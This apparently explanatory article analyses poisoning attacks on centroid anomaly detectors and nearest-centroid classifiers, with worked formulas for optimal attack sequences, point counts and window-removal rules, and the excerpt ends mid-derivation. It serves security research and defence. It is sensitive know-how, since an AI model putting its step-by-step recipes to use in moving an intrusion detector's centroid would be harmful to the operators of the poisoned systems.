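# Poisoning classifiers by shifting their centroids: attacks with perfect knowledge and the defences against them

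## What is a poisoning attack, and what does it mean to know the victim perfectly?

In a poisoning attack, someone adds crafted examples to the data from which a program learns, so that the trained program later makes the errors the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. In the same year, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, worked out in theory how to poison one of the simplest learners, a detector that summarises its data by an average.

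### Points, boundaries and centroids

The designers of a learning program first choose features, which are measurable properties such as the length of a network request or the number of times a word occurs in an email. Each example becomes a list of d numbers, one for each feature. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, d numbers give a point in d-dimensional space, and the distance between two points represents how different the examples are. The training data is the set of points from which the program derives its rule. This rule, called a classifier, gives every point in the space a label, and its decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Barreno and colleagues use the running example of an intrusion detection system, which is software that watches network traffic for break-ins. Its decision boundary separates "normal" traffic from "intrusion".

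The centroid of a set of points is their average. For n points x₁, …, xₙ it is

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

computed one feature at a time. The points (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4), for instance, have the centroid (3, 2).

A *centroid detector* turns this average into an alarm. It measures the distance of a new point x from c and compares it with a fixed radius r:

accept x if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, otherwise raise an alarm

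where ‖x − c‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. With r = 3, the detector in the example accepts (5, 4), which lies about 2.8 from the centroid, and flags (7, 2), which lies 4 away. The accepted region is a ball, so some authors speak of a hypersphere detector. It needs examples of normal behaviour only, which helps where attacks are rare or new. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, list uses in intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and the monitoring of jet-engine vibration. They also point out that a ball is less crude than it sounds. A kernel function compares points as if someone had first moved them into another, usually larger space, and a ball in that space can correspond to quite an irregular region in the original one.

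In Kloft and Laskov's model, the radius stays fixed while the centroid moves. Operators usually tune the radius by hand after looking at the alarms. If the program learned the radius as well, the attacker could poison both.

The *nearest-centroid classifier* needs labelled data from two or more classes. Training consists of computing one centroid per class, c₁, c₂ and so on, and the rule is:

label(x) = the class k for which ‖x − cₖ‖ is smallest

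With two classes, the decision boundary contains the points equally far from both centroids. Squaring the two distances, setting them equal and cancelling the ‖x‖² that appears on both sides gives

(c₂ − c₁) · x = (‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²) / 2

The boundary between the classes is a flat surface (a straight line in two dimensions) that crosses the segment between the centroids at its midpoint and at a right angle. If class 1 has its centroid at (3, 2) and class 2 at (9, 2), the boundary is the vertical line where the first feature equals 6. The classifier assigns the point (7, 2), which the detector flagged, to class 2. It does the same with (1000, 2), because it has no radius beyond which a point is too strange to classify.

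### Why anyone trains on unchecked data

A detector trained once on clean data and never updated could not be poisoned, but normal behaviour changes. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and the sequence of system calls on a computer depends on the applications running on it, so a centroid computed last month may no longer describe normal behaviour. Kloft and Laskov therefore study a detector that updates its centroid after every new point, which is too often for anyone to inspect the points by hand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes periodic retraining as typical of spam filters and virus detectors too. NIST gives an industrial example in which a plant's sensor readings drift over the years, so its operators retrain the attack detector on recent readings. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can make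 a later, real attack look normal.

Faces also change, so a face-recognition system may need to update the template it stores for each enrolled person. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012) discusses systems that add new images to the template during use, provided the images pass a strict threshold meant to keep impostors out. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this updating to take over someone's template.

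The same kind of threshold protects the centroid detector, which in both the 2006 and 2012 analyses learns only from points it already accepts. This keeps extreme values out of the average but still lets in points just inside the ball.

An attacker can poison the data for the first training run as well as the data for retraining. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that gathering and labelling data takes so much time and money that many organisations use data from outside sources they have no particular reason to trust. Kloft and Laskov rule out early poisoning by assuming that the initial training data is clean, so the attacker can only influence their detector later.

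### Poisoning, evasion, and what the attacker wants

NIST sorts attacks first by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, as when a spammer sends messages so that the filter will learn from them. *Evasion* happens at test time, when the model is in use, and changes the input rather than the model. For example, a spammer might misspell suspicious words so that a message gets past the filter. Evasion requires altering the spam or the malicious program itself, which may make it less effective, whereas successful poisoning moves the boundary until the unaltered item falls on the side the attacker wants.

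The second division is by aim. An *integrity* attack makes the model give specific wrong answers that the attacker wants, typically by getting one chosen point accepted, while the system otherwise keeps working. An *availability* attack raises the overall error until the system is useless. An example is Huang and colleagues' dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores the words in each email. The attacker sends messages containing a huge vocabulary, the filter learns to associate all those words with spam, and it starts filtering out legitimate mail until the user switches it off.

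Barreno and colleagues had already drawn most of these distinctions in different words. They called an attack *causative* if it influenced the training data and *exploratory* if it did not. Much of the literature on centroids uses these terms, though NIST's glossary includes neither.

| Older term | Nearest term in NIST's taxonomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causative attack | Data poisoning, a training-time attack | NIST's wider class of poisoning also includes model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly |
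| Exploratory attack | Evasion or a privacy attack, at deployment time | The older term includes probing a model merely to learn about it |
| Integrity attack | Integrity violation | The older definition covers only intrusions that pass as normal |
| Availability attack | Availability breakdown | NIST also counts attacks that slow a system down or waste its energy |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | Part of the names of the poisoning classes | The older scheme treats this as a separate question from integrity or availability |

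The last row matters because the two schemes treat targeted attacks differently. In the older scheme, a targeted attack could still aim at availability. Huang and colleagues built one that makes SpamBayes block a single email the attacker does not want the victim to read. NIST instead defines availability poisoning as degrading the model on all samples, and counts targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. It also adds backdoor poisoning, where the model errs only on inputs that carry a secret pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Unlike an attacker who shifts a centroid, a backdoor attacker has to control test inputs as well as training data.

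NIST and the original papers classify attacks on centroid detectors differently. Kloft and Laskov call their attack a causative integrity attack, and Barreno and colleagues call theirs a causative targeted integrity attack, because in both cases the attacker wants the detector to accept one specific point. NIST lists Kloft and Laskov's paper under availability poisoning, along with the industrial sensor attack, although that attack aims to let real intrusions pass unnoticed. By NIST's own definitions both belong under integrity, which is the better label. The confusion is somewhat understandable, because a ball that moves towards the attacker's point also stops covering some innocent points on the far side, which raises false alarms. But the attacker would rather avoid this side effect, since it may alert the operator.

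### An attacker who can add but not alter

NIST calls the capability behind data poisoning "training data control", which covers both inserting and modifying samples. Work on centroids nearly always assumes the attacker can only insert them. Kloft and Laskov borrow the language of file permissions, saying that the attacker can "append" to the training data but cannot "write" to it. They have in mind web servers, where the operator can reasonably protect the machine that stores the data, but anyone can send the server another request. An attacker who could edit the stored points would hardly need a clever attack, and could probably put that access to better use.

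How natural this restriction is depends on what counts as a point. Huang and colleagues distinguish an insertion model, in which the attacker creates a limited number of points and chooses their content freely, from an alteration model, in which the attacker can change any or all existing points, but only by a limited amount. Spam fits the insertion model, since each message is a point and the spammer writes the whole message. The group's study of a backbone network needed the alteration model, because each point was the volume of traffic on every link during one slice of time, which always included other people's traffic. The attacker could add traffic but not delay or delete anyone else's, and the added traffic altered points that would have existed anyway. A centroid detector that checks individual requests fits the insertion model.

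An attack on a nearest-centroid classifier also depends on who labels the training points. Sometimes the attacker can choose the labels, but often another party assigns them, as when an attacker submits a file to a malware database and antivirus signatures determine its label. NIST calls the second situation clean-label poisoning and considers it the realistic one for supervised learning. The attacker can then use only points that an independent labeller would put in the attacker's intended class.

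### What perfect knowledge covers

What an attacker knows is a separate matter from what an attacker can do. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, break knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm together with the quantity it minimises, and the parameters that come out of training. An attacker with *perfect knowledge* has all four. Against a centroid detector, that means knowing:

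- the points currently behind the centroid;
- the measurements that turn a request or an image into a point;
- the averaging rule, including which new points enter the average and which old ones leave it;
- the present centroid c and the radius r.

The list is partly redundant, because anyone with the data, the features and the exact rule can compute the centroid. But the centroid c changes with every accepted point, so Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the trained model precisely throughout the attack. NIST calls this a white-box attack, and its definition also includes knowledge of any defences in place. For example, an attacker who knows that the operator runs an outlier filter can choose points that pass it.

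The definition of perfect knowledge doesn't include control over the training data or knowledge of future traffic. Barreno and colleagues let their attacker know everything and also supply every new training point, but these are separate assumptions. An attacker may know the centroid exactly and still send only one request in a hundred. When Kloft and Laskov mix innocent traffic into the stream, they model it as random draws, so their attacker knows where the centroid is but not how the next innocent point will move it. Huang and colleagues did study an attacker who knew all future traffic on every link of the network, but they said that nobody could have such knowledge and used the case to find the limits of the attack.

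### Why analysts assume it

The usual justification for assuming perfect knowledge is Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Secrets leak, and a defence that depends on a secret fails once it leaks. Barreno and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

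Kerckhoffs's principle only partly justifies assuming perfect knowledge, because it treats a cipher's method as public but its key as secret. The training data, or the centroid itself, could be considered the detector's key. Kloft and Laskov concede that these may be harder to obtain than the algorithm, but they assume the attacker knows them because someone who listens to traffic for the same application can collect roughly the same innocent data that the detector trains on. This works especially well against a centroid, because an average is easy to estimate from a second sample. It works less well where the data is private. Huang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume more secrecy about data than about algorithms, since many organisations protect user data separately, and they warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic.

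The better argument for assuming perfect knowledge is that it gives an upper bound on the damage a less informed attacker can do. A fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can, by ignoring the extra information, so a defence that withstands the fully informed attacker also withstands the less informed one. NIST gives this as the main reason for analysing white-box attacks.

An experiment with perfect knowledge puts a ceiling on the damage an attacker can do only if it uses the best possible attack. Biggio and Roli give an example from 2013, when Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files against the most aggressive evasion they could devise. It succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they concluded that the detector's nonlinear rule made it robust, but their attack was suited to linear rules. An attack designed for nonlinear rules appeared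 the same year, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable. This problem mostly disappears for several versions of the centroid detector, because Kloft and Laskov prove which attack is best.

An upper bound may still be far above what happens in practice, and Cinà and colleagues make this point about the white-box setting. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) later tested the face-recognition attack under more realistic assumptions about the attacker's knowledge in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, and the attack still worked.

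## How does adding points move a centroid and the decision boundary?

If an attacker with perfect knowledge adds points once and the operator then trains once, the attacker can calculate the result in advance, because the new centroid is a weighted average of the old centroid and the added points.

### The shift from one round of training

Let n clean points have the centroid c. The attacker adds m points, all at the same place p, at a distance R from c. The clean points sum to nc and the added points to mp, so the new centroid is

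c′ = (nc + mp) / (n + m) = c + [m / (n + m)] (p − c)

The centroid moves straight towards p, by a distance of

shift = mR / (n + m)

The fraction m/(n + m) is the attacker's share ν of the training data, so the centroid moves by ν times its original distance from p. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the data moves the centroid a tenth of the way to p.

Usually the attacker has a shift δ in mind and wants to know its cost. Setting mR/(n + m) equal to δ and solving for m gives

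m = nδ / (R − δ)

rounded up to a whole number. With 100 clean points and R = 20, a shift of 2 takes 12 added points, a shift of 5 takes 34, a shift of 10 takes 100 and a shift of 19 takes 1,900. No number of points produces a shift of 20, since the clean points never drop out of the average.

Spreading out the added points doesn't help the attacker. If the points differ, p in the formula becomes their average, and the average of points within R of the centroid is R away from it only if they all coincide.

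### Why the distance needs a limit

With m = 1 the shift is R/(n + 1). One point can therefore move the centroid of 100 others by 5 if it lies 505 away, and by 5,000 if it lies 505,000 away. To put the centroid at any chosen place U, the attacker adds the single point

x = (n + 1)U − nc

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves a version of this for distributed training, where a server combines vectors that several computers send it. If the server takes an average, or any other fixed weighted sum, one malicious computer can make the result equal any vector it likes. To hit U exactly the attacker must know the sum of everyone else's vectors, which is where perfect knowledge comes in. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, draw the general lesson that a defender who trains on all the data without checking it is "doomed to failure", because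 a single point can sometimes change a model arbitrarily. (Some other kinds of average resist outliers much better than the mean does.)

Poisoning a centroid only becomes difficult when something limits R. In a centroid detector, the acceptance rule limits R by requiring every added point to lie within a ball of radius r around the centroid. Barreno and colleagues point out that the best place for an added point is then where the line from the centroid to the target crosses the edge of the ball. Kloft and Laskov prove this by writing an added point as c + b, where c is the centroid and b has length at most r. If a is the unit vector from the centroid towards the target, the progress towards the target is proportional to the dot product b · a, which is largest when b points the same way as a and has length r.

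The relative displacement D, the shift measured in radii, therefore can't exceed ν, the attacker's share of the points, after one round. Moving the centroid by half a radius takes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones, and no single batch can move it by a whole radius. An attacker who can add more points after each retraining can move it further.

The data format can also limit R. Images in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Two such images can be at most √784 = 28 apart, so one added image moves the centroid of 100 others by at most 0.28.

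### Moving the boundary

The boundary of a nearest-centroid classifier is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two centroids, so when one centroid moves along the line joining them, the boundary moves half as far. If a centroid moves sideways, the boundary tilts.

The classifier ignores how spread out a class is. The Stanford NLP Group's *Rocchio classification*, a textbook page that describes the same method under another name, lists this as a weakness because a widely scattered class gets no more room than a compact one. It also helps the attacker, because the classifier treats a class in which ten members lie far from the rest the same as a tight cluster with the same centroid.

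Take a single feature, with 100 points of class A centred at 0 and 100 points of class B centred at 10. The boundary is at 5. The attacker adds ten points at 20 and labels them A. The centroid of A moves to

(100 × 0 + 10 × 20) / 110 ≈ 1.82

and the boundary moves to (1.82 + 10)/2 ≈ 5.91. Every test point between 5 and 5.91 changes from B to A, and nothing else changes. A point at 5.5, for instance, used to be 5.5 from A's centroid and 4.5 from B's. It is now only 3.68 from A's. A point at 6 is still slightly closer to B.

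The damage depends on how many test points lie between the old and new boundaries. If both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the original classifier mislabels 0.6% of each class. After the attack it mislabels 2.0% of class B but only 0.2% of class A, so the overall error rises to about 1.1%. This is a small effect for an attacker who supplied nearly 5% of the training data and wanted to make the system useless, but the attack may work very well for one who only cares about a test point at 5.5.

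A large enough attack swaps the labels on the two sides of the boundary. With 100 added points at 20, the two centroids coincide and the classifier can't separate the classes. With 150, A's centroid is at 12, above B's, and the boundary is at 11. The classifier then labels everything below 11 as B, including practically all the real members of A.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, found the same two outcomes for a different learner, which penalises training points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. They proved that when each class follows a bell curve in one dimension, the most damaging attack needs points only at the two ends of the permitted range, each labelled as the class nearer the other end. This attack either moves the boundary or swaps the classes' sides. A narrower permitted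 range or a wider gap between the classes, relative to their spread, makes both outcomes harder to achieve.

These factors also seem to matter on real data. Suya and colleagues attacked a linear support vector machine, another classifier with a flat boundary, using a poisoning ratio of 3%. The best attacks they tried raised its error by 2.4 percentage points at telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and by 31.9 points on a collection of Enron emails. The gap between the class means, measured at right angles to the clean boundary, was 6.25 standard deviations for the digits and 1.18 for the emails. They acknowledge that this is a correlation across a handful of datasets.

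### Tilting the boundary

With two features the attacker can also turn the boundary. Put A's centroid at (0, 0) and B's at (10, 0), again with 100 points each, so that the boundary is the vertical line x = 5. Ten added points at (0, 20) with the label A move A's centroid to (0, 1.82). The line between the centroids now slopes, and the boundary turns with it by the angle whose tangent is 1.82/10, or about 10 degrees. Its new equation is

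x ≈ 4.83 + 0.18y

The old and new boundaries cross at about (5, 0.91). Test points between the two lines change from B to A above the crossing and from A to B below it.

| Test point | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 10) | B | A |
| (6, 0) | B | B |
| (4, 0) | A | A |
| (4, −10) | A | B |

The two regions that change label are wedges that widen with distance from the point where the old and new boundaries cross. A test set mostly of points near the line between the centroids would show almost no harm, but many points far above or below that line might change label.

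The tilt also depends on how far apart the classes are. If B's centroid were at (2, 0) instead, the same ten points would turn the boundary by about 42 degrees.

### Moving a boundary and moving a ball

An attacker who wants one particular point t accepted faces nearly the same problem with either learner. The centroid must come close enough to t, and the cheapest route is straight towards it. For the detector, "close enough" means within the radius r, so the shift it takes is

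δ = ‖t − c‖ − r

For the nearest-centroid classifier, A's centroid must become closer to t than B's centroid is, which takes

δ = ‖t − c_A‖ − ‖t − c_B‖

The distance from t to class B's centroid replaces the fixed radius. The attacker can also change this distance, unlike the radius, by adding points to class B that push its centroid away from t.

The detector with its centroid at (3, 2) and radius R = 3 flagged the point (7, 2). Suppose its centroid is the mean of 100 clean points. The attacker needs to shift the centroid by 1 and can't place points beyond the edge of the ball, so the attack takes m = 100 × 1/(3 − 1) = 50 points, a third of the resulting training data. Placing all 50 at (6, 2) moves the centroid to (4, 2), and the detector then accepts (7, 2). It also now flags a clean point at (0.5, 2), which it accepted before the attack.

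The classifier with centroids at (3, 2) and (9, 2) put (7, 2) in class 2. Changing this to class 1 requires shifting the class 1 centroid by 2, twice as much as for the detector, but no radius limits R. If class 1 has 100 points, adding 12 points at (23, 2) with the label 1 is enough. A single point is also enough if it can lie slightly more than 202 away from the class 1 centroid.

### What control of the labels adds

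The detector's attacker doesn't need to control labels, because any point the detector accepts counts as normal. But in most of the classifier examples, the attacker placed points deep inside B's region and labelled them A. A clean-label attacker cannot choose the labels, a restriction NIST calls a "label limit".

The example with one feature can show how much this power helps the attacker. Added points must now lie between −20 and 20, and an independent labeller labels every point below 5 as A and every point above 5 as B. The attacker again wants B points to be classified as A, so the boundary has to move to the right.

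| Ten points added at | Label | Is the label correct? | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | No | 5.91 |
| 10 | A | No | 5.45 |
| 20 | B | Yes | 5.45 |
| just under 5 | A | Yes | 5.23 |

False labels double how far the attacker can move the boundary to the right, but ten genuine B points at 20 also move it that way by pulling B's centroid to the right. False labels have this advantage because the range is limited. If points could lie as far out as 30, ten correctly labelled B points there would also move the boundary to 5.91. An attacker who wants A points to be classified as B doesn't need false labels even within the original range, because ten genuine A points at −20 move the boundary to 4.09.

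An attacker who adds only correctly labelled points can't make the classifier swap the two classes' sides. If all the training points lie on the correct side of the true boundary, so does each class's average. The attacker can push the learned boundary a long way, or tilt it by almost 90 degrees, but can't tilt it further.

False labels can also make poisoned points easy to detect. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Vascon and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on linear classifiers that places falsely labelled points where the other class is densest. Each point is a combination of real examples of that class, and the attacker needs only a sample of similar data, not the training set. The attack lowered accuracy about as much as slower methods that search for the most damaging point, and sometimes more. But *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and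 Gursoy, 2025) shows that the poisoned points cluster near the mean of the class they are placed in, far from the mean of the class they are labelled as. A distance threshold based on this identified every poisoned point in tests on two image collections, with no false alarms. The check was designed for this one attack, so it may work less well against others.

Some attackers can change labels without adding points. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with training data to get a loan approved. It measures robustness by the fewest label changes that could produce the wrong decision. For a nearest-centroid classifier, relabelling moves a point from one class's average to the other's. If ten of the B points at 10 become A points, the boundary moves to 5.45, as it would if the attacker had added ten new A points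 at 10.

*Paragraph*, a study of attacks on the worm-signature generator Polygraph, showed that an attacker can keep a learner from becoming accurate even if all the training data is correctly labelled. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) worked out when this is possible for learners that fit every training point, assuming that some rule available to the learner is perfectly correct. Adding correctly labelled points can't raise such a learner's overall error much, because it must still fit all the original points, but the attacker may be able to choose which test points it gets wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the true label is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, and the learner predicts "positive" on the longest interval that contains no negative training example. The attacker adds correct negative examples everywhere except in the gap around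 the target, so that gap becomes the longest and the learner labels the target positive.

The limit on overall error doesn't protect a nearest-centroid classifier, because the classifier doesn't have to fit its training points. In the example with one feature, if the range were unlimited, a single correctly labelled B point at 1,020 would move B's centroid from 10 to 20 and the boundary from 5 to 10. If B's clean points are spread evenly around 10, the classifier would then label half of them A.

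## What is the attacker's best sequence of points, and how many does it need?

One batch of added points can't move a centroid detector by a whole radius, because every point in the batch has to lie inside the ball as it was before the attack. But each time the detector retrains, the ball moves a little, and the attacker can place the next point further out. By repeating this often enough, the attacker can move the ball any distance. The number of points needed depends mostly on whether the detector ever discards old data.

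Research on this question began with a system that a Berkeley group built to spot virus-infected computers by their outgoing email, which Nelson (2010) describes in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. The group never considered that an attacker might contaminate the training data. Nelson took up the problem in a 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper with Anthony Joseph, and replaced the email system's detector with a ball because a ball was easier to analyse. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit those two works with the first analysis of this attack. Barreno and colleagues, including Nelson and Joseph, published a version of the analysis in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later extended it to detectors that discard old points.

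In the basic setting, the detector starts with n clean points and a fixed radius r, and it learns only from points it accepts. The attacker has perfect knowledge and supplies every new point.

### Why the greedy attack is also the best one

Let t be the target, the point the attacker wants the detector to accept, and let a be the vector of length 1 that points from the initial centroid c₀ towards t. After i attack points the centroid is at cᵢ, and the relative displacement is

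Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

The attack succeeds once D reaches δ/r, where δ = ‖t − c₀‖ − r is the shift that brings t inside the ball. For the detector with its centroid at (3, 2) and radius 3, the target (7, 2) requires D = 1/3.

Kloft and Laskov call an attack *greedy-optimal* if every point moves the centroid as far towards the target as one point can. As in a single batch, the best point is c + ra, where the line from the current centroid c to the target crosses the edge of the ball. If the detector holds N points including this one, the centroid moves by r/N and D rises by 1/N.

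A greedy attack, which makes every step as long as possible, gains the most in total. The most a step can gain is 1/N, which depends on how many points the detector holds and not on where they lie, so taking a shorter step early can't make a later one longer.

### A detector that never forgets

If the detector keeps every point, it holds n + 1 points after the first attack point, n + 2 after the second, and so on. Adding up the steps gives

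Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)

Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, because the curve falls towards 1/(n + k) over that interval. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area between n and n + i, which is ln(n + i) − ln(n). This is Kloft and Laskov's bound:

Dᵢ ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of points an attacker needs:

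i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The bound is very tight. For n = 1,000 and D = 2, it gives a minimum of 6,390 points, and adding up the fractions one by one shows that the attack succeeds with 6,393.

Each accepted point increases the number of points the centroid averages over, so the next one moves it less. With 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs about 1,700 attack points to move the centroid by one radius, about 4,700 more to move it by a second and about 12,700 more for a third. Each further radius takes e ≈ 2.7 times as many points as the one before.

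Repeated retraining also reduces the number of points needed for short moves. With 100 clean points, the attack on (7, 2) took 50 points in a single batch, but 40 are enough if the detector retrains after every point. The attacker places the first at (6, 2), on the edge of the original ball, and the last at about (6.98, 2), just short of the target.

### When the detector retrains in batches

When a detector retrains once a night, the attacker also has to decide how to divide M points among T rounds of training. Barreno and colleagues solved this problem for a detector that has a starting position but no clean data.

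Within a round, all the attacker's points go to the same place on the edge of the current ball. Let Mᵢ be the number of points the attacker has added by the end of round i. The points from round i then make up a share 1 − Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ of the data, and the centroid moves by that share of a radius. In the first round there is no other data, so the centroid moves by one full radius. Over T rounds the displacement is

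D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M_{T−1}/M_T)

The attacker wants the sum in brackets to be as small as possible. Since one point moves the centroid a full radius in the first round just as well as a thousand would, M₁ should be 1. The fractions in the brackets then multiply to 1/M, because everything else cancels. When positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest if they are all equal, so each fraction should be M^(−1/(T−1)). This gives the best cumulative count and the furthest the attacker can get:

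Mᵢ = M^((i−1)/(T−1))

D ≤ T − (T − 1) · M^(−1/(T−1))

The second line is only a limit because the ideal counts are rarely whole numbers.

With 10,000 points and five rounds, the attacker's best running totals are the whole numbers 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which move the ball by 5 − 4 × 0.1 = 4.6 radii. Sending 2,000 points in every round moves it by only 2.3. Sending all 10,000 in the first round moves it by one radius, which a single point would have done, and makes the centroid much harder to move afterwards. Another 10,000 points in the second round would then move it only half a radius, but after a small first round they would move it nearly a whole one. Sent one per round over 10,000 rounds, the same 10,000 points would move the ball by 9.8 radii.

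Nelson noticed that the attacker's problem is equivalent to an old puzzle about how far a stack of blocks can lean over the edge of a table. Each block is two radii long, and its mass represents the number of points in one round. The centre of mass of the blocks above any block must lie over that block, and the overhang is longest when it lies exactly over the edge. The best stack has light blocks at the top and much heavier ones at the bottom. Clean data acts as an extra weight on the outer edge of the top block.

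Adding the clean data changes the answer considerably. Without it, Barreno and colleagues' formula is useless for targets within a radius of the ball, since one point is enough to reach them. With n clean points, the same argument about equal fractions gives

M ≥ n · [(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

For T = 1 this is the formula for a single batch, and as T grows it approaches n(e^D − 1). For n = 1,000 and D = 2, the cost falls as the attacker takes more time:

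| Rounds of retraining | Attack points needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 26,000 |
| 5 | about 11,860 |
| 10 | about 8,310 |
| 100 | about 6,540 |
| No limit | about 6,390 |

In the attack with three rounds, the detector's data grows from 1,000 points to 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000. In each round, the attacker's new points make up two thirds of the data and move the centroid by two thirds of a radius. Retraining less often therefore slows an attack down. An attacker in a hurry then needs many more points, but one who can wait a hundred rounds or more needs few extra.

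### A detector that forgets old points

Kloft and Laskov called the exponential cost "surprisingly optimistic", but they didn't think it would help much in practice, because a detector that keeps everything follows changes in normal behaviour more and more slowly. Nelson conceded the same thing about the original model. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied a detector with a finite window, which always holds n points and discards an old point x_old whenever it accepts a new point x:

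c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n

They considered four rules for choosing the point to discard.

| Rule | What the detector discards | Effect of the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average-out | An imaginary point at the centroid | D = i/n |
| Random-out | A point chosen at random | D = i/n on average |
| Oldest-out | The point that arrived first | Up to twice as fast as average-out |
| Nearest-out | The point closest to the new one | Linear, at a speed that depends on the dimension |

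Average-out is the easiest rule to analyse and the cheapest to run, because the detector needs to store only the centroid. Putting x_old = c into the update gives c′ = c + (x − c)/n. The best new point is again c + ra, so every step moves the centroid by exactly r/n, and after i steps

D = i/n

The steps no longer shrink, because the number of points the detector averages no longer grows. An attacker needs nD points to move the centroid D radii, so the number of points grows in proportion to the distance.

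Under random-out, the attacker can't predict which point will leave. But the average position of a randomly chosen point in the window is the centroid, so the expected step is the same as under average-out. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, give the expected displacement as i/n. Any single attack may move the centroid somewhat more or less than that.

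For oldest-out, Kloft and Laskov observe only that the attacker knows in advance which point will leave and can plan for it. The rule is also worse for the defender because the oldest point is usually the one furthest behind the moving centroid, so discarding it pushes the centroid forward. Once all the clean points have gone, the newest point lies one radius r ahead of the centroid and the oldest lies about one radius behind it, so each exchange moves the centroid by about 2r/n. In the first n steps, while the clean points are still leaving, the centroid moves about 1.7 radii instead of one.

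For n = 1,000, the approximate costs are:

| Displacement needed | Never forgets | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

(The last column assumes that the clean points leave in no particular order.)

When the target is distant and the centroid must shift by five radii, the attacker needs 30 or 50 times as many points if the detector keeps its old points than if it discards them. Discarding them makes little difference when the target is just outside the ball and the shift is only 0.18 radii.

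### Replacing the nearest neighbour

Nearest-out seems to defend well against an attacker who piles up points in one place. If the attacker keeps adding points on the edge nearest the target, each new point replaces the previous attack point, which was in almost the same position, so the centroid barely moves. The rule also keeps the window varied, because a new point can only replace a similar one.

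The attacker therefore has to choose which old point to replace as well as where to put the new one. Kloft and Laskov solve this by dividing the space into *Voronoi cells*, one for each point in the window. The cell of a point xⱼ contains every position that is closer to xⱼ than to any other point in the window, so a new point in that cell replaces xⱼ. The gain from replacing xⱼ with x is

(x − xⱼ) · a / n

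For each cell, the attacker looks for the position that maximizes this gain while staying inside both the cell and the acceptance ball. The attacker then sends the best position across all n cells, which typically lies in a corner of its cell or where the cell meets the edge of the ball.

Standard optimisation software can do this search efficiently because most of the constraints are simple. The boundary between two cells is a flat surface halfway between two points, as in a nearest-centroid classifier, and only the ball adds a curved constraint. The attacker can also save time by skipping a cell when a quicker calculation shows that it can't beat the best position found so far.

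As the ball moves, an old point's cell may end up completely outside it. The attacker can then never replace that point, because the detector would reject any new point placed in the cell. Kloft and Laskov call such points "immune". These points stay in the window and hold the centroid back. To avoid this, the attacker must first replace the points whose cells are about to leave the ball, even if another replacement would gain more at that moment.

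Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack because its speed depends on the complicated shapes of the cells, and they couldn't derive a formula for it. They drew 100 points from a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, and set the radius so that the detector would reject about one innocent point in a thousand. Then they attacked in a random direction for 500 steps, enough to replace the whole window five times. They repeated this in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, averaging ten runs for each number of dimensions.

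The displacement grew linearly in every case, so nearest-out doesn't make the attacker need exponentially many points again. In low dimensions the ball moved about ln(6) ≈ 1.8 radii in 500 steps, which is the distance the formula gives for a detector that never forgets. In high dimensions it moved farther than the five radii that average-out allows in the same number of steps. The speed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions and levelled off once there were more dimensions than points.

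High dimension helps the attacker because it makes the cells large. A step gains at most about the size of a cell, divided by n. Kloft and Laskov estimate that size by imagining each cell as a small ball of radius ρ and supposing that n of these fill the acceptance ball of radius r. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so nρ^d ≈ r^d, or

ρ ≈ r / n^(1/d)

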